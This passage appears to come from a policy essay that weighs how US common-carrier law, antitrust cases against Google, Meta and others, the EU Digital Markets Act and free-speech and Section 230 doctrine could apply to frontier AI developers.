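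The Court repeated this ruling in November 1897, in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co*. It also let railroads justify charging more for a shorter trip by citing competition at the more distant town. That competition was usually why they charged more, so the ban on such pricing now had little effect. Justice Harlan, who had also dissented in the *Civil Rights Cases*, protested that the commission could no longer do "anything of an effective character". The commission won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

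President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to let the Interstate Commerce Commission revise railroad rates, with the new rates taking effect immediately unless a court reversed them. The Hepburn Act of 1906 largely granted his request. After a complaint and a hearing, the commission could now set a maximum rate that took effect without a lawsuit, and a railroad that objected had to go to court itself.

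Before 1906, a railroad that challenged a rate order kept collecting the old rate until the case ended. Afterwards it usually had to charge the lower rate while it litigated, unless a judge suspended the order. Congress had passed a law within months of *Wabash*, but it took another nineteen years to pass one that worked. A duty to serve AI customers would need to take effect before litigation ends, because developers replace their models far more often than railroads replaced their track, and a similar delay would make the remedy useless.

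### The telegraph and the election of 1876

The Supreme Court decided *Munn* on March 1, 1877. The next day, according to Oxford University Press, a special commission finished its work and Rutherford Hayes was declared president. Hayes, a Republican, had won fewer popular votes than Samuel Tilden, and the result depended on disputed returns, mainly from three southern states. Western Union carried most of the country's telegrams, and the Associated Press, the leading news agency, depended on its wires. Both allegedly used their positions to help Hayes, the agency by slanting its news and Western Union by letting his allies read Democrats' telegrams.

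The evidence against the news agency is fairly strong. William Henry Smith, who ran its western organisation, was a friend of Hayes and had promoted his candidacy, and letters between them survive. The case against Western Union is more circumstantial. Congressional committees subpoenaed thousands of telegrams during the dispute, so Republicans could have obtained Democratic messages without the company secretly passing them on. Showing that either company changed the outcome would be even harder, because the special commission settled the disputed returns by eight votes to seven along party lines.

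No federal telegraph law followed directly. In 1910, 34 years after the election, the Mann-Elkins Act brought telegraph and telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission as common carriers. It also strengthened the ban on short-haul overcharging that the Court had weakened in 1897. The Communications Act of 1934 moved these companies to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the railroad model of reasonable, non-discriminatory rates.

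Those duties would not have prevented most of what the critics alleged. A company can carry both parties' telegrams at the same price and still read one party's messages, and a duty to carry messages equally doesn't govern what a news agency writes in its own reports. A separate provision of the 1934 act addressed leaks by barring people who handle messages from divulging them. Similarly, an AI developer could give a competitor full access to its model on equal terms and still learn a good deal from the competitor's prompts.

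Equal access later helped make the internet possible. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) recalls that the researchers who began linking computers in the late 1960s used the existing telephone network instead of building their own. They could expand their experiment into the internet because the network's owner had to give others access on non-discriminatory terms. Public funding, open technical standards and antitrust action, including the later break-up of AT&T, also helped.

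### Which businesses qualify

Judges and scholars disagree about what makes a business a common carrier. Justice Thomas listed several explanations in 2021: the business has substantial market power, it holds itself out as open to the public, or it has become a matter of public concern. A business can meet one of these tests and fail another. For example, a corner shop is open to everyone but has no market power. A company that makes a crucial military component may have a monopoly and great public importance without ever having offered to serve the public.

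Ray thinks the confusion comes from merging two older bodies of law. One covered innkeepers and those who carried people or goods for the general public, and it protected travellers and shippers who were easy to exploit. The other covered companies that used a privilege from the state, such as a legal monopoly or the power to take land, and owed service to the public in return. Railroads belonged to both groups. Telegraph companies needed access to land but did not carry physical property, and courts struggled to decide how many of a carrier's duties to impose on them. Ray says Waite made matters worse in *Munn* by extending the public-interest idea to any property whose use the public has an interest in.

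The table applies the competing tests to three businesses.

| Test | Railroad in the 1880s | Home broadband provider | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Strong in a town with one line | Strong where few networks reach the home | Disputed |
| Open to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes for most models, no for restricted ones |
| Public importance | High | High | High and rising |
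| Privilege from the state | Often took land by legal power | Often runs cables along public land | Usually none |
| Carries people or goods | Yes | No | No |

Under Ray's tests, a developer is not a common carrier, so someone it turned away would probably have no common-law claim. A legislature has more freedom. Since 1934, when the Supreme Court upheld New York's minimum price for milk, legislatures have not had to show that a business belongs to a special class before regulating its prices. Whether a company is a common carrier still matters for claims not based on a statute, for the company's free speech rights, and for any statute that uses the term.

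### Broadband and the limits of an old statute

The fight over net neutrality shows how much can depend on a statute's wording. Net neutrality rules stop a broadband provider from blocking, slowing or favouring particular websites. The FCC imposed them in 2015 by classifying broadband as a common carrier service, dropped them in 2018 and restored them in 2024, as control of the White House changed.

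The Sixth Circuit ended that cycle in January 2025, when it set aside the 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185*. Under the Communications Act, as Congress amended it in 1996, a company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a "telecommunications service", which means sending information the user chooses between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A company that offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming" or retrieving information provides an "information service" and is not subject to common-carrier duties.

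The FCC argued that broadband providers only connect people to websites, and that the websites supply the information. The judges replied that a provider offers an information service if it gives users the ability to retrieve information, which broadband plainly does. The FCC objected that this reading would make telephone companies information services too. The judges disagreed because a telephone line transmits what a caller says and does not retrieve stored data. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's changing interpretations, but since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

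The result did not depend on how many American households subscribe to broadband (more than 90 per cent) or how many providers a household could choose from. The 2024 order had waived several traditional duties, including rate regulation, which shows that government can require equal treatment without setting prices.

The ruling is likely to last for some time. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Won't Revive Net Neutrality Rules* reported that no Sixth Circuit judge asked for a vote on rehearing the case. In August 2025, the public-interest groups that lost announced that they would not seek Supreme Court review (Free Press, *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review*, 2025). Andrew Jay Schwartzman, a lawyer for one of the groups, says the Sixth Circuit's ruling conflicts with rulings in two other circuits, and he expects another case to reach the justices (Broadband Breakfast,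 *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now*, 2025). State net neutrality laws remain in force.

AI models fall even more clearly outside the carrier definition. A broadband provider can at least argue that it delivers data unchanged, but a chatbot generates something new in response to a question. Both sides in the Sixth Circuit accepted that online services are information services, and the FCC's own list of what those services did included machine learning. The FCC therefore cannot make a developer a common carrier by reclassifying it, and Congress would have to pass a new law. A state could try first, but almost every request to a hosted model crosses a state line, so the developer would probably raise a modern version of the objection that succeeded in *Wabash*.

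### The case for treating developers as utilities

A start-up might build a coding assistant on a developer's model that competes with the developer's own coding assistant. The developer can charge the start-up more, delay its access to the newest model or refuse to serve it. A duty to serve would give the start-up access, and a non-discrimination rule would entitle it to the same model version, speed and price as the developer's own product team.

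Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest case for rules of this kind in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and some operate in several layers at once, so they can favour their own products in the layers above. They propose equal access and public, uniform prices for cloud computing, and say that similar rules could cover foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) and the interfaces through which software uses them. They argue that AI is not changing too fast to regulate, because the industry's structure changes slowly even though its products change quickly. They also warn that a government that waits will face companies with more political power to resist.

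They prefer separation as the remedy for the cloud layer, and trace it to the Hepburn Act, which barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake so that they could not favour their own freight. A similar rule might stop cloud companies from owning models or applications. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a duty of equal treatment, because a regulator can more easily see whether a company owns a business than whether it secretly favours that business.

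Rate regulation would fit AI models badly. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion training a model. Customers must cover $1 billion a year if the regulator spreads that cost over three years, but all $3 billion in the first year if the model is out of date by the end of it. The regulator would also have to decide how much failed research to include, and whether customers of today's model should pay for the next one. Requiring developers to publish their prices and offer all customers equal terms would avoid most of these calculations.

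### Competition, safety and capture

Opponents of equal-access rules can point out that customers can choose among developers. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) supports such rules but also cites signs that models are becoming a commodity, as competition and open models reduce profits. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat much larger American companies with a fraction of their resources.

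Narechania and Sitaraman reply that open models still need chips and cloud computing, and that big companies often absorb or outlast open-source rivals. They cite Linux, an open-source operating system that never displaced Windows on the desktop, but the example is selective because Linux runs most of the world's servers. Their point about chips and cloud computing is stronger. They count Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the three companies that dominate the cloud, and nearly every developer needs a large supply of computing. The case for a duty to serve is therefore better at present for the cloud than for models. Waite reasoned in *Munn* that nine firms were too few once they agreed on their prices, which suggests that the case for models could grow stronger if their developers did the same.

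A duty to serve everyone is harder to apply to frontier AI because developers sometimes have good safety reasons to refuse. A railroad that carries a sealed crate does not help the crate's owner use what is inside, but a model that answers a question about building a weapon might help someone build it. A literal duty to serve everyone would also stop a developer from limiting its strongest model to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

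Even common carriers could turn away dangerous goods and disorderly passengers, and the law condemned only *unjust* discrimination. Brookings would likewise make access subject to national security and safety protections. A workable duty for AI developers would cover who gets access and on what terms, but let the developer decide what the model refuses. A refusal to explain how to make nerve gas would be lawful if it applied to every similar customer.

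Deciding which safety reasons are genuine is difficult. A developer that keeps its best model for selected companies may be preventing cyberattacks, but it also gives those companies a head start over their competitors. If it cuts off a rival for suspicious use, the evidence is in its own logs, and publishing its detection methods could help people evade them. A regulator could require written criteria for restricted access and inspect individual decisions in confidence. To do this well, it would need people who understand the threats, many of whom work for the developers.

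This makes capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, a serious risk. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became Attorney General, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and could be useful to the railroads. Congress had created the commission to protect shippers, but after it gained control of interstate trucking in 1935, it protected carriers from competition by restricting new entrants and letting established companies set rates together. Congress removed most of those controls in 1980.

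Narechania and Sitaraman concede that regulation can create barriers to entry. The size of the danger depends on the regulator's powers. A commission that approves prices or licenses new developers can give an established company something valuable. Established companies have much less to gain from a rule that makes the largest developers publish their terms, give notice of changes and treat competitors equally, and Congress could exempt new entrants from it.

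## Using competition law against dominant technology companies

A duty to serve everyone regulates how a dominant company treats its customers but leaves it dominant. Competition law targets the dominance itself, or at least the methods a company uses to protect it. In the United States, it grew out of some of the same disputes over railroads. Standard Oil, the most famous early target, had built its position partly on secret shipping rebates from railroads, which smaller refiners could not get.

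### What a monopolization case must prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to monopolize a market. Courts read this to mean that a company may not gain or keep monopoly power by shutting rivals out. Being large, or even being the only seller, is legal, and a company that wins its market with a better product may keep it and charge high prices. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, once independent of the president), state attorneys general and injured companies can bring such cases.

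A plaintiff usually begins by defining the market. Two products belong to the same market if customers can reasonably use one in place of the other. The definition can greatly change a company's market share. Suppose a developer answers 60 of every 100 questions put to chatbots. If the market also includes search engines, and they answer another 200, the developer's share drops from 60 per cent to 20.

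Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competitors. Judges usually infer it from a large market share that newcomers would find hard to erode. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought 90 per cent was enough, doubted that 60 or 64 per cent was, and was certain that 33 per cent was not.

The plaintiff must also prove exclusionary conduct, meaning conduct other than competition on the merits that reasonably appears capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. The company can then try to show that its conduct benefited competition, for example by producing a better product. If it fails, a court can break the company up, make it license what it owns, or impose rules on its conduct.

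### What earlier remedies achieved

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies, but the break-up was only partly responsible for the competition that followed. Standard's share of refining had already fallen from about 90 per cent to about two-thirds before the judgment, as drillers found oil in Texas and elsewhere. Competition also returned slowly after the break-up. Each shareholder received a stake in all the new companies, so John D. Rockefeller and his partners still owned large parts of every one, and many of the companies kept to their old sales territories for years.

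In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephones, from its equipment maker, Western Electric. Under the 1956 settlement AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Martin Watzinger and three other economists measured the effect by comparing later citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that other companies owned. They found that innovation building on Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent, mostly because of young and small companies. They found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market that had prompted the lawsuit.

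The likely reason, which Lawrence points to in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, is that Bell did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines. A rival could use Bell's patents to build a telephone, but its customers could not connect it to Bell's lines. After the FCC began to loosen that rule in 1968, the number of equipment makers nearly doubled within a few years.

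In 1982 AT&T agreed to a break-up in which it gave up its local telephone companies, which had been a captive market for Western Electric. The local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 per cent four years later. Lawrence also cites research showing that patenting in telecommunications became faster and more varied, while Bell Laboratories went on producing as many high-quality patents as before. He was policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had won the break-up, so he may not be impartial. Digital technology was also changing the industry, but such a steep fall in Western Electric's share is hard to explain without the settlement.

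In June 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for its other software. A year later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by keeping a rival browser off new computers. But it reversed the break-up order because the judge had held no hearing on remedies, had explained the order poorly and had talked secretly to reporters. Microsoft then settled, agreeing to let computer makers promote rival software and to disclose technical information that other programs needed to work with Windows. Windows remained dominant on personal computers. Many people in the industry believe that fear of another lawsuit kept Microsoft from crushing Google when Google was small, which is plausible but very hard to test.

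The contrast between 1956 and 1982 shows that access to a monopolist's technology helped newcomers in markets the monopolist did not control. To compete in the monopolist's own market, they also needed a way to reach customers.

### The Google search case

The case against Google covers both its search business and its frontier AI business. The Justice Department and eleven states sued in 2020, and Colorado led a parallel suit by 38 jurisdictions. After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta held in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out his findings. It is one side's account, but it quotes the judge closely and notes that Google has left many of them unchallenged.

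Google wanted the market to include specialised sites such as Expedia. Mehta found that only a general search engine answers queries of every kind and directs people elsewhere on the web, and that specialised sites complement it. In the market he defined, Google had 89 per cent of queries and Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6 per cent.

The illegal conduct was a set of contracts under which Google paid browser companies, phone manufacturers and wireless carriers to make it the only preset search engine on their products. In 2021 the payments came to $26.3 billion, almost four times all of Google's other search costs. Users can change the preset engine but rarely do, and about half of all American queries went through presets that the contracts covered. Rivals lost the data on what people search for and click on, which a search engine needs to improve. Google trained one part of its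 ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Better results brought Google more users and advertising money, and that money paid for the next round of contracts. Mehta also found that the payments to Apple, $20 billion in 2022, discouraged Apple from building a search engine.

Google says it won "fair and square", MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. It argues that Apple and the browser company Mozilla chose the search engine their users liked best and that earned them the most. Google may well have had the best product, but that does not explain why its contracts had to exclude other search engines. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be allowed to preset another engine while keeping its share of Google's revenue, and Google refused.

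Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He denied the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser because the evidence did not tie Google's dominance closely enough to the illegal contracts. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying to be the preset search engine, as long as its partners can change the setting each year. Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index data, along with some of its data on users' searches. For five years it must supply them with search results and text advertisements. A competitor may use Google's results for no more than 40 per cent of its queries in the first year, and for a falling share after that, so that it has to build its own engine. The final judgment, issued in December 2025, sets up a six-year framework, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v.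 Google* (2025).

The two sides had finished gathering evidence on liability in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time Mehta chose the remedies, he thought that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). It made him more willing to let the market work, partly because AI companies had more money to compete with Google than existing search engines did. It also led him to widen the order, which bars Google from using exclusive contracts to promote its own AI products and lets AI companies that plan to compete in search qualify for the data and the results.

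Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that Google is exceptionally well placed to turn its search monopoly into dominance of generative AI. The government originally asked that Google also sell its stakes in rival AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request before the remedies hearing.

Both sides have appealed. Google disputes the liability finding and the duties to share. The government has accepted the ruling on Chrome and wants only a ban on payments for search placement. It argues that Mehta should have asked whether competition could recover without a ban before considering the income Google's partners would lose. He had acknowledged that partners would tend to stay with Google because it can pay more. The experience with the Bell patents supports the government's position, because Google must share its data but can still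 outbid everyone for the best route to users. Mehta has said he may reconsider a ban if competition does not return.

The D.C. Circuit will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Meanwhile, the parties are disputing what Google must hand over. In October, Google told the trial court that the enforcers' demands went beyond the court's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). In November, the committee of technical experts overseeing the remedy reported that Google could feasibly supply results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means giving a model search results so that it can base its answers on them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). An AI company could then presumably show Google's results to users but not have its chatbot use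 them to write answers, which is probably the use it would want most.

### How a changing market defeated the case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, two months after the government sued Google. The FTC claimed that Meta had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It lost in November 2025 after a six-week trial.

The agency had defined a market for "personal social networking", in which people keep up with friends and family. Facebook and Instagram's only competitors there were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* that separating social networking from social media might once have made sense but no longer did. Friends' content now took up only 17 per cent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, according to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*. They mostly watched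 short videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. Meta had no monopoly once the market included TikTok and YouTube.

According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Boasberg also held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of its position when it bought the two companies. The agency sued under a statute that lets courts stop a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so his reading has a basis in the text. The FTC has appealed, and an official there complained that the approach let the judge ignore Meta's misconduct. The D.C. Circuit will hear this appeal in January as well.

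Timing helps reconcile the Google and Meta rulings, despite their different outcomes. Google's share of search had risen from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020, so chatbots arrived too late to affect the finding that it had broken the law and influenced only the remedy. Meta's market changed before Judge Boasberg decided whether the company had a monopoly. If his rule survives, slow cases will favour defendants whose products change quickly, such as AI developers, whose models change faster than most products.

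The FTC reviewed both of Meta's purchases at the time and declined to challenge them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. It would have had an easier case then under merger law, because the Clayton Act of 1914 bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, without requiring proof that a monopoly already exists.

### Fixed duties in the European Union

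The EU has tried to avoid these long trials. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes the same list of duties on every company that the European Commission designates as a "gatekeeper" between businesses and their customers. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove that a practice harmed competition. It normally designates companies that meet size thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU and annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion. A gatekeeper must let rivals' products work with its own, let users take their data elsewhere, and limit how far it favours its own services. The designated companies include Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

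Regulators say the law has made it easier to move data between services, but they are assessing their own work. Apple says the law weakens privacy and security and delays new features (Jacobs, *EU is considering new rules for cloud and AI*). Regulators also have to apply its duties to services that lawmakers did not have in mind. The law covers cloud computing and virtual assistants, but the Commission is still considering whether an AI system counts as a virtual assistant.

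By early December 2026 the Commission had designated no AI chatbot and no cloud service under the DMA. Cloud services are closer to designation. In June the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers even though they fall below the numerical thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It cited high switching costs and found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud provider. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on November 30 that a final decision was due within weeks. If the Commission confirms its view, the companies will have six months to comply.

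So far AI companies have mostly benefited from the DMA. Under a July 2026 decision, chatbots that search the web can qualify for Google's search data. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* also describes measures the Commission has drafted that would make Google's Android phones work properly with rival AI services. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" in August, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law about illegal content and risks to the public. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that its search function averages about 159 million monthly users in the EU. That is well above the DMA's user threshold, so the obstacle to bringing ChatGPT under the DMA is its legal category.

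### Where frontier AI is concentrated

A monopolization case is easiest to imagine against the suppliers that AI developers depend on. Nvidia had at least four-fifths of the market for AI chips by most 2025 estimates, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made nearly all of the most advanced ones. In cloud computing, Amazon had 28 per cent of the world market in early 2026, Microsoft 21 and Google 14, according to figures cited by CNA. Together they had 63 per cent, but none comes close to Judge Hand's threshold alone. American law has no good way to deal with a market that a few companies share without conspiring.

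The cloud companies also own stakes in the developers. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and held roughly 27 per cent of it after a restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then. An FTC staff report of January 2025 found that such deals required developers to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud, and gave investors access to confidential technical and business information. An investor might use that information to compete with the developer, or might favour its partner when computing is scarce. But these ties have not stayed exclusive. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon.

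The market for the models themselves is clearly competitive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and Chinese developers give away the weights of theirs. Lawrence points out that mobile telephony, which also needs billions of dollars before the first sale, supports several national networks. He also sees two ways competition could weaken. Popular models may improve faster because they learn from more users, as Google's search engine did, and developers could use restrictive licences to control the applications that others build on their models. A developer that banned its business customers from offering a rival's model would repeat Google's conduct. This would break Section 2 of the Sherman Act only if the developer also had monopoly power, though a different section of the Act can apply to exclusive contracts at lower market shares.

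For now, a monopolization suit against a model developer would probably fail because the plaintiff could not prove market power, and the market might change considerably before a verdict. Enforcers are more likely to make a difference by reviewing investments and acquisitions before they close.

### Power that competition law does not measure

Market power is power over prices and rivals. A company can lack it and still have decisive power over a government or a public. Suppose an army has spent a year building its planning software around one developer's model, and the developer then refuses to supply the model because it objects to how the army uses it. Three other companies may sell models that are just as good, but the army couldn't switch to any of them by next week. A court applying Section 2 would find no violation, because the developer lacks market power and its refusal sends competitors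 a customer rather than excluding them.

A developer can also influence public opinion without having a monopoly. With 30 per cent of the chatbot market, it could shape what tens of millions of people read about an election, and Judge Hand was certain that a 33 per cent share is not a monopoly. Users can switch to another chatbot, but they have no reason to if they don't notice that the answers are slanted.

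Competition law helps indirectly, because a developer's decisions are less final when it has rivals, but it can also work against restraint. A developer that refuses to sell tools for mass surveillance may lose the contract to one that agrees. All the developers could prevent this by jointly promising to refuse, but that promise could be illegal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers could try to distinguish a promise about uses from a rule about prices, but they would be taking a legal risk that each could avoid by adopting the policy independently.

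## Free speech rights and immunity as defences for technology companies

When competition law or a duty to serve restricts how American technology companies do business, they often argue that the restricted choices are speech. If a court agrees, the government must justify the law under a demanding test, and it often fails. Companies also have a second defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which blocks many lawsuits over material that other people post. Internet companies have relied on both defences since the 1990s. AI developers have a plausible claim to free speech protection, but their claim to Section 230 immunity is much weaker.

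### What the government has to prove

How closely a court examines a law depends on why the law restricts speech. Suppose a city bans loudspeakers that play anti-war speeches. The ban depends on the message, so a court applies strict scrutiny. The city must show that the ban serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do so. Few laws survive this test, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*.

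If the city instead bans all loudspeakers after ten at night, the ban covers every message, so a court applies intermediate scrutiny. The city must then show that the ban serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Laws about ordinary business conduct, such as minimum wage laws, usually face neither test, even when the employer is a newspaper.

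### Radio, newspapers and cable

In November 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free airtime to reply, and in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent. Because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the Court treated a licence as a privilege granted by the government, which could require the holder to share it. The justices ranked the audience's interest in hearing different views above the broadcaster's interests.

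Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers, again unanimously. Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply for free if asked. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the state legislature, demanded that the *Miami Herald* print his replies. His lawyers argued that a few companies owned most newspapers and that hardly anyone could afford to start a new one. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court struck down the law despite this argument, because choosing what to print is the editor's job. It added that an editor who must print a reply after every attack may decide to avoid controversy. Under the two rulings, a newspaper with a local monopoly has more freedom to refuse a reply than a radio station with a dozen competitors.

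In 1992 Congress required cable companies to set aside up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the Supreme Court refused to apply *Red Lion*, because cable has no shortage of frequencies. But it also distinguished cable from newspapers, because a cable company controls the wire into the home and can cut a station off from its viewers, while even a dominant newspaper cannot stop readers from buying another one. The Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the requirement applied regardless of what the stations broadcast. It asked for more evidence, then upheld the law five to four in 1997.

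A chatbot does not use scarce broadcast frequencies or control the cable into a customer's home, and a customer can open a competing chatbot in another browser tab. *Tornillo* is therefore the closest precedent if a chatbot's output counts as its developer's speech. A duty to sell start-ups access to a model at the standard price is more like the cable rule, because it does not depend on what the model writes. A law dictating what a model writes about abortion would be much more like Florida's right of reply.

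### Social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative views. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's law covered platforms with 100 million monthly users or $100 million in annual revenue, and among other things barred them from banning candidates for office. Both states required platforms to explain removals to affected users. The laws also affected companies well outside their intended targets, including Etsy, Yelp and the hiking app AllTrails, according to *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional.

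NetChoice, a trade association, sued to block both laws. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law and another upheld Texas's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings. Justice Kagan wrote that a platform that removes, labels or demotes posts under its own standards creates a compilation of speech, as a newspaper editor does, even if it lets most posts through. Texas wanted to correct the balance of views that users saw. She wrote that the government may not do so by interfering with private speech, and that the Texas law would therefore probably fail even intermediate scrutiny as applied to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube.

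The Court still sent the cases back, because NetChoice had attacked the laws in their entirety. A challenger who does that must show that a law "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its plainly legitimate sweep" (quoted in ABA Journal). Nobody had compared the laws' unconstitutional applications with their constitutional ones. As Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown* explains, the analysis might differ between direct messages and a news feed. All nine justices agreed on this point. Goldman (2024), a law professor who welcomed Kagan's opinion, expected a final answer to take years.

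Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called everything else in Kagan's opinion non-binding, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court sends major internet case back to the lower courts*. He may be technically right, but lower courts seldom ignore reasoning that five sitting justices have endorsed.

In a footnote to the majority opinion, Kagan said the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Barrett asked separately whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts. Alito pointed out that even the people who build such models often cannot explain the models' decisions. Hyperdimensional counts eight justices as sceptical about protecting AI curation, but four of them had only set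 the question aside.

States have used this gap to regulate what children see. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires parents' consent before a platform shows children algorithmic feeds. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what a user will find interesting are not protected speech. A company therefore has a stronger speech claim if it says it chooses what people see than if it says it only gives them what they want. In October the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's restrictions on children's social media accounts survived intermediate scrutiny.

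### A restriction that survived

In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its American operation by January 19, 2025. If it did not, American companies could no longer host the app or offer it for download. TikTok argued that its recommendation algorithm was speech. The Civitas Institute, a Texas research centre, doubts that an algorithm is self-evidently speech but acknowledges that *Moody* helped TikTok's case.

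The Supreme Court ruled against the company in *TikTok v. Garland*, one week after hearing the arguments and without a dissent. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the law was aimed at a foreign adversary's control of the app and did not single out any message. The Court found that keeping the Chinese government away from data on about 170 million Americans was an important enough interest. It did not rest its decision on the government's other fear, that China would secretly manipulate the feed, which comes closer to an objection to content. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, until a joint venture took over the American business in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping less than a fifth of the venture.

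Congress could use the same reasoning against a chatbot that sends Americans' prompts to servers in China. The reasoning would be weaker against a Chinese open-weight model that an American company runs on its own machines, because the developer never receives the data.

### Section 230 and the cases that widened it

In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe, which did not review what users posted, much like a bookshop, liable only for material it knows or should know about. In 1995 another court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, liable for everything on its message boards, because it removed some offensive posts. Together the rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

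Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. Its main sentence, which Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* quotes in full, provides that an online service shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from someone else. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

The case that made this immunity so broad was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in them. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats, and at one stage his phone rang about every two minutes. He told AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. The rule for bookshops might have helped him, because AOL knew about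 the problem. But the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a service even after someone had notified it. The judges worried that a service would otherwise delete anything that anyone complained about.

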